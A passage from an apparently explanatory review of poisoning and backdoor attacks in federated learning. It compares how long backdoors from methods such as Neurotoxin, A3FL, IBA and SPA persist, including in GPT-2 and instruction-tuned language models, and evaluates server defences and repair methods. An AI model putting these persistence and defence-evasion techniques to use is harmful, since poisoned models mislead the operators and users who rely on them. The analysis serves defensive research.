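| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 57.8% | 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues kept the total number of poisoned pixels roughly equal, but the new attack used 14 malicious updates and the original used four. The original attack also became more persistent when they spread it over 14 rounds without increasing the total number of poisoned pixels, so part of the new attack's gain came from poisoning more rounds. Lian and colleagues later found, similarly, that the number of attackers explained most of the apparent benefit of splitting a trigger.

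The server used a learning rate of 0.1, so 120 honest rounds moved the model about as far as 12 rounds of plain FedAvg would. The backdoors would probably have faded in fewer rounds under plain FedAvg.

### Triggers fitted to the model

The attacker can also adjust the trigger to suit the current model. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this with a small patch of pixels. The attacker first trains a copy of the global model to classify patched images correctly, imitating a server that knows the trigger and tries to remove it. The attacker then adjusts the patch until it works on both the global model and the copy.

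In the main durability test on CIFAR-10, the server drew ten of 100 clients per round and used norm clipping. Five of the clients were malicious for 100 rounds, so they contributed about 50 updates. The attack's success rate was still above 80% when training ended 1,000 rounds later, while the success rates of the four other attacks soon fell below 50%.

Another test in the same paper shows how much the copy contributed. It used 20 malicious clients, the same 100-round window and plain FedAvg.

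| Rounds after the attack | Full method | Optimised trigger without the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 97.7% | 93.4% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% | 69.0% |

The optimised trigger stayed above the 50% threshold for more than 1,000 rounds, even when it had not been prepared to resist removal. Using the copy raised the final result by about 16 percentage points.

Neither test includes a control run, although optimised triggers can work even on an unpoisoned model. Training by honest clients on the target class also helps preserve the features that such a trigger exploits, so part of the attack's success 1,000 rounds later may not come from the poisoning.

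*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a separate network to generate a faint disturbance for each image. It also kept the backdoor away from the parameters that honest training changes most, as in Neurotoxin. One of 200 clients was malicious and took part every tenth round, with ten clients per round. The researchers removed this client after round 200 on MNIST and round 400 on CIFAR-10. They do not mention a defence in this test. Over the next 250 rounds, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.9% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 87.5% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10.

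The comparison attack used a split trigger with four malicious clients and no enlarged updates. Its success rate fell from 99.7% to 38.6% on MNIST and from 69.6% to 42.6% on CIFAR-10. By the 50% measure, the split trigger lasted between 200 and 250 rounds on both datasets, while the generated triggers lasted more than 250.

*IBA* reports a success rate of about 9% without an attack, which does not show how much the poisoning contributed. In the first stage of the attack, the malicious client submits honest updates while it trains the generator, aiming for 85% success against its own honestly trained model. The generated perturbations can therefore work before any backdoor exists. They were stronger at that stage than later, so the 85% does not apply directly to the later ones. Isolating the effect of poisoning would require testing the final generator on a model from a run without poisoning.

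The same question arises for *SPA*, a 2025 attack whose backdoor in an image classifier stayed above 90% success for more than 900 rounds. The server had no defence and drew ten of 100 clients per round, so the only malicious client took part about ten times during its 100-round attack window. It trained the network to give triggered images the same internal features as images of the target class. It also optimised the trigger to push the current model's predictions towards that class, exploiting an existing weakness that the paper calls a "natural backdoor".

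Other results in the paper also raise doubts about how much of the success came from poisoning. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor reached 67.0% success without a defence, but only 0.4% with Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to the others. *SPA* reached 99.9% without a defence and almost 100% with Multi-Krum. The server may have accepted *SPA*'s malicious updates because they looked normal, but the results would be similar if the trigger worked without them.

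Another 2025 paper, *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposes a method called EDBA and reports that its backdoors are durable. The attacker adjusts the trigger so that the model's output for a triggered image differs as much as possible from its output for the plain image. This is meant to make the backdoor a separate task that honest training affects less. Before poisoning, such a trigger could cause many errors without causing the one the attacker wants, so a control run might find a lower success rate than for triggers optimised towards a target class.

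### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the main results. The server drew ten clients per round in all six experiments.

| Attack | Data | Total clients | Malicious participation | Defence | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Reddit text | 8,000 | One client in each of 40 rounds | Norm clipping | Above 50% for 67 rounds |
| Chameleon | CIFAR-10 | 100 | One client in each of 230 rounds | Norm clipping | Above 50% for 1,106 rounds |
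| 14 trigger combinations | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 14 enlarged updates | None | 79.5% after 120 rounds |
| *A3FL* | CIFAR-10 | 100 | About 50 updates in 100 rounds | Norm clipping | Over 80% after 1,000 rounds |
| *IBA* | CIFAR-10 | 200 | One client every tenth round until round 400 | None mentioned | 83.2% after 250 rounds |
| *SPA* | Images | 100 | About ten updates in 100 rounds | None | Over 90% for more than 900 rounds |

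In Dai and Li's direct comparison on CIFAR-100, Chameleon lasted between 1.1 and 5.9 times as long as Neurotoxin, depending on how they divided the data. The 16-fold difference in the table is not a reliable comparison because the two figures come from different kinds of data and from attacks of very different lengths.

The results for *A3FL* and *SPA* are easier to compare. In both studies, the attack window lasted 100 rounds, and honest clients made two passes over their data per round with a learning rate of 0.01. But *A3FL* had five times as many malicious clients and was tested against norm clipping, and both studies give only minimum lifespans.

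EDBA's durability results are hard to compare with those of *A3FL* or *SPA* because its attack window lasted 400 rounds. Honest clients in its image tests also made 12 passes over their data per round, according to the paper's table of settings. If learning rates and dataset sizes were equal, each round would include about six times as much honest training as a round in the other two papers.

A longer attack can also make up for a simpler trigger. In *A3FL*, the ordinary attacks' success rates soon fell below 50% after a 100-round attack window. In the later BackFed benchmark, which used a 300-round window and twice as many malicious clients, a fixed pixel pattern lasted almost as long as the A3FL trigger over 300 rounds of honest training.

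### Larger models and low-rank adaptation

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, using the same Reddit phrases, 40-round attack and norm clipping. After the attack ended, the ordinary backdoor succeeded much more often than in their smaller recurrent network, and Neurotoxin added little. They concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from models with greater capacity.

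Model size may not explain the difference, because the two networks also differ in design and were attacked at different times. The attack on GPT-2 began in round 0, while the attack on the smaller network began in round 2,000. GPT-2's accuracy on its ordinary task was also still rising during the attack, from 28.7% to 30.3%.

Dai and Li found that a striped-wall backdoor faded sooner in a 34-layer image network than in an 18-layer one. They ran the attack for 230 rounds with norm clipping, and measured lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack before the backdoor's accuracy fell below 40%. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 215 rounds to 13, Neurotoxin's from 221 to 7, and Chameleon's from 1,120 to 567. With the racing-stripe trigger, however, Chameleon lasted longer in the deeper network. A larger model can make a backdoor more or less persistent, depending on the task and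 the attack.

Many developers now fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. Let $W_0$ be one of the model's original weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, clients train 8,000 numbers instead of a million and need to send only those to the server. A malicious client's backdoor also has to fit into *A* and *B*.

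In 2025, Vuillod and colleagues studied how LoRA affects how long backdoors last in federated learning. They found that optimally injected backdoors lasted longer at lower LoRA ranks. The optimal injection condition matters because rank can also affect how well the attack installs the backdoor, and a stronger backdoor lasts longer.

The result is surprising if persistence depends mainly on finding parameters that honest clients leave alone. A lower rank gives the attacker fewer parameters to choose from, so the backdoor and the honest task should interfere with each other more. But a lower rank also restricts honest training. If *G* is the gradient of the honest loss for the full matrix *W*, one step with learning rate η on *A* and *B* changes *W* by approximately

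$$-\eta\,(G A^\top A + B B^\top G)$$

whereas ordinary training would change it by −η*G*. The matrices $A^\top A$ and $BB^\top$ have rank at most *r*, so with a small *r* much of the honest gradient may have no effect on the model in that step. Honest training then has fewer ways to change the features on which the backdoor relies.

This restriction could explain the longer lifespan, but it also applies to the attacker's training. A direct test would be to inject the backdoor at a low rank, then continue honest training from two copies of the model, one at that rank and one with extra rows and columns added to *A* and *B*. If the restriction on honest training is the cause, the backdoor should fade sooner in the higher-rank copy.

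## Keeping poison out and removing what got in

A server can filter each round's updates before averaging them, or it can repair the global model afterwards. A filter controls only what the server adds to $w_t$, so any poison already in $w_t$ from earlier rounds carries over into the new model. Suppose an attack has moved one parameter by 0.1 before the server installs a perfect filter in round 100. The filter rejects every later malicious update, but the 0.1 fades only as fast as it would have if the attacker had left in round 100.

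Sun and colleagues make this point about server-side defences in general. How fast an existing effect fades depends on the curvature of the honest clients' losses, which the server cannot observe. Label flips usually fade within a few rounds of honest training, so a good filter may be enough against them, but defending against durable backdoors may also require repairing the model.

### Capping the size of updates

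In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length *C* and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

In the earlier model-replacement example, the malicious client reported a change of 80 in *b* so that the average over ten clients would be 8. With each client's change capped at 8, the average rises by only 0.8, and the trigger does not yet work. The attacker has to build up the backdoor over several rounds instead of installing it with one enlarged update.

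The operator has to know how long honest updates normally are, because a cap that is too low slows honest learning. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called FLAME, which solves this by setting the cap at the median update length. FLAME also groups updates by direction and adds noise.

Clipping does little against poisoned updates of ordinary size, such as those from the cat-to-dog label flip that Jebreel and colleagues tested. Several of the longest-lasting backdoors in the previous section also came from experiments that used norm clipping.

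### Median and trimmed mean

The server can also replace the average of each parameter with the median or the trimmed mean, which extreme values influence less.

Suppose nine honest clients change a parameter by −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and a malicious client changes it by 1. The average change is 0.1, the median is 0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 0.025.

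Rahman and colleagues compared rules for combining client updates on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which swapped all their labels in pairs. On IID data, accuracy averaged over all 100 rounds was 47.2% with plain averaging, 63.9% with the median and 63.8% with the trimmed mean. However, the operator needs an estimate of the share of malicious clients to choose how much the trimmed mean should trim.

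Both rules work best when honest clients mostly agree. If only one client in ten holds a certain class, its changes for that class look as extreme as an attacker's, and the server discards them. The server can discard corrections in the same way. Suppose poisoning has left a parameter at 0.1 instead of 0, and only one of ten honest clients has data that push it back. That client sends a change of −0.1, and the other nine send 0. Plain averaging removes a tenth of the poison in that round, but the median change is 0, so the poison remains.

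### When plain averaging does better

Peng and colleagues proved that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than robust rules under label poisoning. Let *f* be the share of malicious clients. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, and *A* the largest distance between any malicious client's gradient and that average. They measure error by the average squared length of the gradient of the honest loss. After long training, the guarantees are, up to constant factors,

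$$\text{averaging: } f^2A^2 \qquad\quad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{f^2\xi^2}{(1-2f)^2}$$

Averaging includes the poisoned updates, but a false label can distort a gradient by only a limited amount, which limits *A*. The trimmed mean's error depends on ξ because the trimmed mean can discard honest updates, and the more honest clients differ, the further the result can stray from their average. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, *A* is at most of the same order as ξ. In that case, averaging's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible for any rule that does not know which clients are malicious.

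Their experiments used ten clients, one with false labels. On IID data, averaging was clearly the least accurate rule for a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits. When each client held only one class, averaging was the most accurate rule for every model, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. No rule reached the accuracy of training without an attack. Only the malicious client held its class, so no rule could have learned that class from correct labels. The differences between rules must come mainly from the other nine classes. A robust rule could lose any of these by discarding updates from the only client that held it.

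The result requires very uneven data and malicious clients that train as prescribed, since a client that tampers with its update can make *A* arbitrarily large. The guarantees describe the worst case, and the trimmed mean's guarantee weakens sharply as *f* approaches one half. Yet in the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, where 40% of clients were malicious and the data were only moderately uneven, the trimmed mean did better than averaging, at 59.7% against 51.0%.

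### Finding clients with flipped labels

A flipped label directly changes the last-layer weights of only the source and target outputs, so a server can compare those weights instead of whole updates. Tolpegin and colleagues collect the weights of the suspected source class's output from each update over many rounds. They standardise the weights, then use principal component analysis to reduce each update's set to two numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 2% to 20% of clients malicious, the honest and malicious updates formed visibly separate groups. The server can then block the clients in the malicious group. If it does not know the source class, it has to repeat the analysis for every class.

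They tested this method only on IID data. In Rahman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, its average accuracy was 70.3% on IID data but 53.6% on moderately uneven data, little better than plain averaging.

Jebreel and colleagues proposed a related defence that estimates which source and target classes are under attack and clusters the gradients for those two classes' outputs. They report that it works however the data are distributed. Peng and colleagues tested a version of this defence, LFighter, and found that it performed worse than averaging when each client held one class. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because Jebreel and colleagues assume that, for data this uneven, there are fewer attackers than clients holding the target class. The test by Peng and colleagues did not meet that assumption, since it had one attacker and one client holding the target class.

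In AntiFLipper, a defence proposed by Rahman and colleagues, each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own labelled data and reports it to the server. The predictions of a model trained mostly on correct labels will not match flipped ones, so malicious clients report low accuracy. Each of the *N* clients starts with a trust score of 1/*N*. In every round, the server computes the squared difference between a client's accuracy and the average, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds the result to the client's score if its accuracy is above average or subtracts it if below. The server then rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights when it averages the clients' updates. From the third round on, it counts the rounds in which a client's score is below 0.0005, and permanently excludes the client after six such rounds.

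In the main tests, 40% of the clients were malicious, and the server found all of them by round 18 without excluding an honest one. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.1% on IID data and 68.2% on uneven data. The extra evaluation added about 11% to each client's computation, or about 1% when the client used only a tenth of its data.

These attackers falsified every label they had. In IID data with ten classes, relabeling one class as another falsifies only about a tenth of a client's labels, so the accuracy gap between honest and malicious clients is at most about ten points. With a ten-point gap and eight malicious clients out of 20, each malicious client would be six points below average and lose about 0.0004 of trust per round. Its trust score would take roughly 150 rounds to fall from 0.05 to the threshold, longer than the whole CIFAR-10 experiment.

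The method also depends on software that prevents clients from reporting a false accuracy. It is not well suited to detecting backdoors either, because a backdoored model's predictions increasingly match the attacker's false labels as the attack succeeds.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

*FLTrust* (2020) proposes that the server collect a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and use it to judge the clients' updates. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the global model on this data, which gives it a reference update $\Delta_0$. It scores each client by the cosine of the angle between the two updates and sets negative scores to zero:

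$$s_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

It then rescales every client's update to the length of the reference update and averages them with the scores as weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k}\sum_k s_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the reference update is (1, 0), and the poison acts on the second parameter. An honest client sends (2, 0) and a malicious one sends (3, 4). The honest client gets a score of 1 and the malicious client 0.6. After rescaling, their updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is (0.85, 0.3). Plain averaging would have given (2.5, 2). The poison is much weaker but still present, because the malicious update points partly in the same direction as the reference update.

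Perifanis and Pavlidis applied FLTrust to the sketch classifier they had attacked with label flipping and a pixel backdoor. The server kept 100 images per class from the model's original training. The table compares the malicious clients' weight and the attack success rate (ASR) under the two rules.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Weight, FedAvg | Weight, FLTrust | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
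| Label flipping | 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Label flipping | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

As long as some clients were honest, clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the control run. FLTrust never completely excluded any client. It gave honest clients average scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. The backdoor's success fell by much more than the malicious clients' weight did, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute this partly to the rescaling.

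With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% in the last ten of 50 rounds, so FLTrust may only have delayed it. Each setting had one run. When every client was malicious, the server had only poisoned updates to average, because its own update affects the clients' scores and lengths but enters the average only if every score is zero.

The main drawback is the need for clean data. A developer who first trained the model centrally can keep some of that training data, as in this case. In other projects, the server may have no suitable data. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to FLTrust in *FedSurrogate*.

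### Replacing suspicious layers

Abacha and colleagues propose a filter that needs no clean data. They assume that most clients are honest and that a backdoor affects some layers of the network more than others. In each round, the server finds the five layers where the clients' updates differ most in direction. It clusters the clients by those layers alone and provisionally trusts the largest cluster.

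Honest clients with unusual data may fall outside that cluster, so the server then checks how each client's updates have aligned with the average over past rounds. This check can clear a suspect or make a trusted client a suspect. The server keeps the updates of clients that remain suspect, but replaces their five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

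The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with uneven data. They covered three attacks: an ordinary backdoor, a split trigger and Neurotoxin. Across four image datasets, the attack success rate never exceeded 2.1%. The table shows averages over the three attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Server rule | Clean accuracy | ASR | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 81.9% | – |
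| FLAME | 83.3% | 1.8% | 32% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7% | 1.8% | 8% |

FLAME stopped the backdoors equally well but flagged almost a third of the honest clients and lost nearly seven points of accuracy. FedSurrogate's largest loss on any dataset was 3.2 points. The experiments measured only prevention, so they do not show whether FedSurrogate would help a model that already contained a backdoor.

### Adding noise where the honest loss is flat

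Sun and colleagues designed FL-WBC ("White Blood Cell for Federated Learning") to repair a poisoned model during ordinary training. Honest clients add noise to the parameters where their own loss has little curvature, because the effects of poisoning are likely to persist there.

A client estimates the curvature from its own training steps. If a parameter moves by almost the same amount in two successive steps, its gradient has hardly changed, which suggests that the loss is nearly flat in that direction. Let $\hat w_{i+1}$ be the parameter after an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η. The client draws a random number Υ with mean zero and adds ηΥ to the parameter if

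$$\frac{\big|(\hat w_{i+1}-w_i)-(w_i-w_{i-1})\big|}{\eta} \;\le\; |\Upsilon|$$

In tests with one falsely labelled image, this method removed the attack's effect in one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, and lowered clean accuracy by less than 5%. The researchers counted the effect as removed when the model's confidence in the false label fell below 50%. For the same loss of accuracy, the standard privacy methods, which add noise to all parameters, took more than five rounds on IID data and more than ten on non-IID data.

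With ten falsely labelled images, FL-WBC needed one round to repair the model and reduced clean accuracy by less than 3% on IID data and less than 10% on non-IID data. Adding noise to all parameters reduced it by more than 9% and more than 40%, respectively, for the same protection. Non-IID data make the repair harder because they leave each client's loss flat in more directions.

The operator doesn't need to know anything about the attack, but honest clients must run modified training software and store two earlier copies of the model. Sun and colleagues expect the method to work against backdoors as well, though they tested it only on mislabelled images. In the two-number model, random noise would have to move *b* a long way before a strong backdoor stopped working, so removing one could require more noise and reduce accuracy more.

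### Retraining on trusted data

A server with clean data can use it to retrain the global model. This can directly correct the effect of flipped labels, but clean data, like the honest clients' data, doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger. To remove a backdoor, retraining therefore has to change the model more than ordinary rounds do, for example by using a higher learning rate, which can also damage what the model has learned.

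Fenaux and colleagues adapted a retraining method that raises the learning rate to a high level in its first phase. On federated models, the high rate often made the gradients grow out of control and ruined the weights, so they capped the size of each gradient. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is about 4% of the training data and fewer than the average client held. More data helped little.

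"Hammer and Anvil" reports that retraining removes backdoors whose updates differ only slightly from honest ones, but strongly embedded backdoors survive unless the retraining is heavy enough to damage the model too. Filters, by contrast, catch large deviations more easily than small ones. The Hammer and Anvil defence therefore filters the updates first and then retrains the global model.

Attackers who know which defence a server uses have often defeated it. Fenaux and colleagues broke all 13 existing defences they tested with at most four malicious clients out of 20. In their tests of Hammer and Anvil, the attackers also knew the defence and could see every honest update. The table shows the six versions they tested on CIFAR-10, each with a different filter, against attackers who could control up to eight clients.

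| Filter combined with retraining | Malicious clients needed to break it | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Robust median of means | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

The researchers call the first three versions undefeated, but they treat any attack success rate below 50% as safe. With uneven data, the rate reached 37.9% for Multi-Metrics, so the model still gave the attacker's chosen output for more than a third of the triggered images. The version with the lowest attack success rate also had the lowest clean accuracy.

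In 11 of 12 tests of these three versions against four published attacks, the attack success rate was about 4% or lower. FedSurrogate had lower attack success rates and higher clean accuracy in its own CIFAR-10 tests, but those tests used half as many malicious clients and no attacker that knew every honest update. The two defences can't be ranked without testing both against the same attackers with the same training settings.

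### Returning to an earlier model

If the server has saved checkpoints, which are earlier versions of the global model, it can restore one from before the attack. This removes the attack's entire effect, including any part that no test would reveal, and requires no clean data.

However, the operator must know when the first malicious update arrived, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. A backdoor that builds up over many rounds can have a success rate near zero in the first few, but a checkpoint from those rounds would already contain part of it. If the operator cannot tell when the attack began, the only safe starting point is a model that no suspect client helped to train, which may mean starting over with newly initialized parameters.

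The server also loses all the honest training since the checkpoint. At the pace of the Japanese Gboard model, repeating 500 rounds would take a little over six days. The temporary loss of clean accuracy depends on how much the model had improved since the checkpoint, and may be small late in training. Before restarting training, the operator has to block the malicious clients or install a filter, because otherwise they could poison the model again.

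### Unlearning a client's contribution

Federated unlearning aims to produce the model that training would have produced without certain clients. The exact method is to return to the model from before those clients first took part and repeat the later rounds without them.

An approximation that takes less computation is to subtract the malicious clients' stored contributions from the current model. Suppose a malicious client moved a parameter by 0.1 and honest training has since halved the change to 0.05. Subtracting 0.1 leaves the parameter 0.05 below its clean value, as far off as before. But if changing the parameter does not affect the loss on honest clients' data, honest training leaves the full 0.1 in place and subtraction removes it exactly. Subtraction should therefore work best on poison that honest training does not remove. Where it overshoots, further honest rounds should correct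 the error.

The operator must know which clients were malicious and must have kept their updates. For a network with 10 million parameters at four bytes each, the updates from ten clients over 1,000 rounds take up 400 gigabytes. Both methods also remove whatever the clients contributed honestly, which could lower accuracy on a class that few other clients have examples of. Unlearning can also activate a dormant backdoor, as in the BadFU attack.

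### Checking a repair without the trigger

After a label-flipping attack, an operator can check the repair by measuring recall for each class on a trusted test set. Accuracy on clean inputs is little help in checking whether a backdoor with an unknown trigger is gone, because the attack may hardly have changed it.

An operator who returns to an earlier model or exactly repeats training relies on the record of who took part as evidence that the poison is gone. The restored model contains no poison if no malicious client contributed to it, but if the operator has overlooked one, tests on clean data may not reveal the mistake. Subtracting stored updates only approximates retraining. An operator could check the result against an exact repetition, but would then no longer need the approximation.

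Fenaux and colleagues looked for a way to decide when to stop retraining. They compared the epoch that had the highest clean accuracy with the best epoch among those where the attack success rate was below 50%. These were the same epoch in all 12 combinations of three defences and four numbers of malicious clients. An operator could therefore reasonably stop at the highest clean accuracy, but this would not confirm that a particular backdoor had been removed.

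FL-WBC has a similar problem. Sun and colleagues knew which images the attackers had mislabelled and could track how the model classified them. An operator without that knowledge would have to choose the noise level and the number of rounds in advance. Planting a test trigger and checking that the repair removes it is also unreliable, as the document-retriever experiment showed.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

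Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which rules out most of these filters. The server cannot take a median, cluster the updates or calculate FLTrust scores, and FedSurrogate cannot compare layers. The server also cannot cap each update unless clients supply a cryptographic proof that their updates are within the limit. It has no individual updates to subtract for unlearning either.

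FL-WBC still works because honest clients add the noise before they mask their updates. Retraining and returning to a checkpoint require only the global model, though the operator has less evidence about when an attack began and who carried it out.

AntiFLipper could be partly compatible with secure aggregation, since clients report their accuracy separately from their updates. The server could exclude clients with low trust before it collects the masked updates from the rest. Weighting those updates by trust would require each client to multiply its own update by its weight before masking it. The accuracy report also reveals something about a client's data, especially if the client has few examples. Rahman and colleagues also cite a label-flipping defence that combines secure aggregation with calculations on encrypted updates, which protects privacy better but requires more computation.

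## Whether a short attack could harm a deployed system

How much protection an operator needs depends on whether a short attack could harm the deployed system. For that to happen, the server must select the attacker's clients, their poison must survive averaging and existing safeguards, the effect must last until the operator releases a model, and the attacked inputs must then occur in use. In a network of phones, the biggest obstacle is probably getting enough clients selected. In a small group of institutions, the server selects every member, so the risk depends mainly on whether any member would attack or unknowingly train on false data.

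### How many devices an attacker needs

Researchers disagree widely about how many clients an attacker could control. Fenaux and colleagues allowed up to 8 of 20 (40%), based on the common assumption that most clients are honest. Many defences need that assumption to work, but it is little evidence of what attackers can achieve. According to *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), shares of roughly 0.01% to 10% are considered practical in the literature.

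In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue for the low end of that range in phone networks. They put the limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%.

Even a small percentage of the phones in a large system can be many devices. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggests that a realistic phone system has at least ten million users and selects 100 to 1,000 per round. The table assumes ten million phones, 1,000 selected per round, and Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per phone.

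| Share of phones | Number of phones | Cost of buying them | Average number selected per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | $25 million | 100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 0.1 |

In the best-known Neurotoxin experiment, one of the ten clients in each of 40 rounds was malicious, so the attacker supplied a tenth of each average. An attacker would need a million phones to supply the same share on this phone network. With 10,000 phones, the attacker would still have about one client in each round, but that client would supply only a thousandth of the average.

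Besides paying for hardware, an attacker who tampers with updates has to avoid malware scanners and Android's device checks, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly, by stealing passwords or faking clicks on advertisements. They also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. If an attacker could simulate thousands of phones on one computer, the costs in the table would no longer apply.

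### One client, selected once or every round

In this example, a phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected in each round. Over 5,000 rounds, it has a 39% chance of taking part at least once and a 9% chance of taking part more than once. Operators can limit repeat participation further, as Google did with its English Gboard model. A short attack on a phone network therefore requires many phones that each take part once.

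Some studies report success with only one malicious client. *DOPA* reports success rates of 70% to 100% in most of its tests, which covered 12 defences. But the server selected 10% of the clients in each round, so the attacker would take part about five times in 50 rounds on average. On the ten-million-phone network, one phone would wait an average of 50,000 rounds to be selected five times, or about 21 months at the pace of the Japanese Gboard model. *DOPA* also fits its trigger to the model, and such triggers can partly work even on a model that hasn't been poisoned.

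The result is more relevant to projects among hospitals or government agencies. If five hospitals with equal amounts of data trained a model together, each would contribute a fifth of the average in every round. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such projects because the members are bound by contract, maintain their software professionally and risk criminal liability.

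They did test data poisoning, in simulations where some customers or patients of 50 institutions supplied false data. The false data had no effect, whether they were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The result may not apply to smaller projects, because one fully poisoned institution is 2% of a group of 50 but a third of a group of three. The attacks were untargeted, so they don't show whether false data could install a backdoor.

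### Honest clients that hold poisoned data

An attacker may not need to control any client. *ProtegoFed* (2026) studies a scenario in which an attacker with no access to the training publishes or supplies poisoned question-and-answer pairs, and honest clients unknowingly train on them.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten honest clients fine-tune 7-billion-parameter language models for 100 rounds. When 10% of all the training examples contained the backdoor, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. When 2% contained it, spread evenly across the clients, the rate was still above 70%.

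Concentrating the poison in a few clients made the attack much less effective. When one client in ten had poisoned examples, making up a tenth of its data, the success rate was below 1%. It rose above 60% when four clients were affected. In that case 4% of all the data was poisoned, twice as much as when the poison was spread evenly across clients and the success rate exceeded 70%. How widely the poison is spread may therefore matter as much as the amount.

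The results are more mixed than the abstract suggests when it calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, two filters that reject unusual updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. They failed once most clients had poisoned data, because the poisoned updates were then the usual ones. This could happen if the members of a project all train on the same poisoned public dataset.

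Such poisoning is also a continuing attack, not a short one, because the false examples stay in the clients' datasets and affect every round until someone removes them. The backdoor therefore doesn't have to last through a long period of honest training.

### What ordinary safeguards stop

Two studies of realistic settings are more reassuring than most of the attack literature. In the digit experiment from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the attackers targeted certain writers' 7s, and malicious clients enlarged their updates. Thirty clients took part in each round. On average, one malicious client took part in every round when 3.3% of clients were malicious, and in every tenth round when 0.33% were. The paper concludes that the attack became less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

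Clipping also helped, even though the attackers knew the limit. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped an attack that took place in every round, while barely affecting accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but worked better with a small amount of random noise added.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on larger simulated populations. The table shows the accuracy they report in their introduction for plain averaging, with no defence.

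| Data | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With clipping, the loss in accuracy was below one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients tampering with their updates, clipping kept the loss below five percentage points.

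The exact figures need some caution. For handwriting, the results section gives losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, instead of two and ten. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the simulation must have approximated that share. The reported accuracy is also the highest in any round, which hides damage in the others. An operator would need a good test set to pick that round's model for release.

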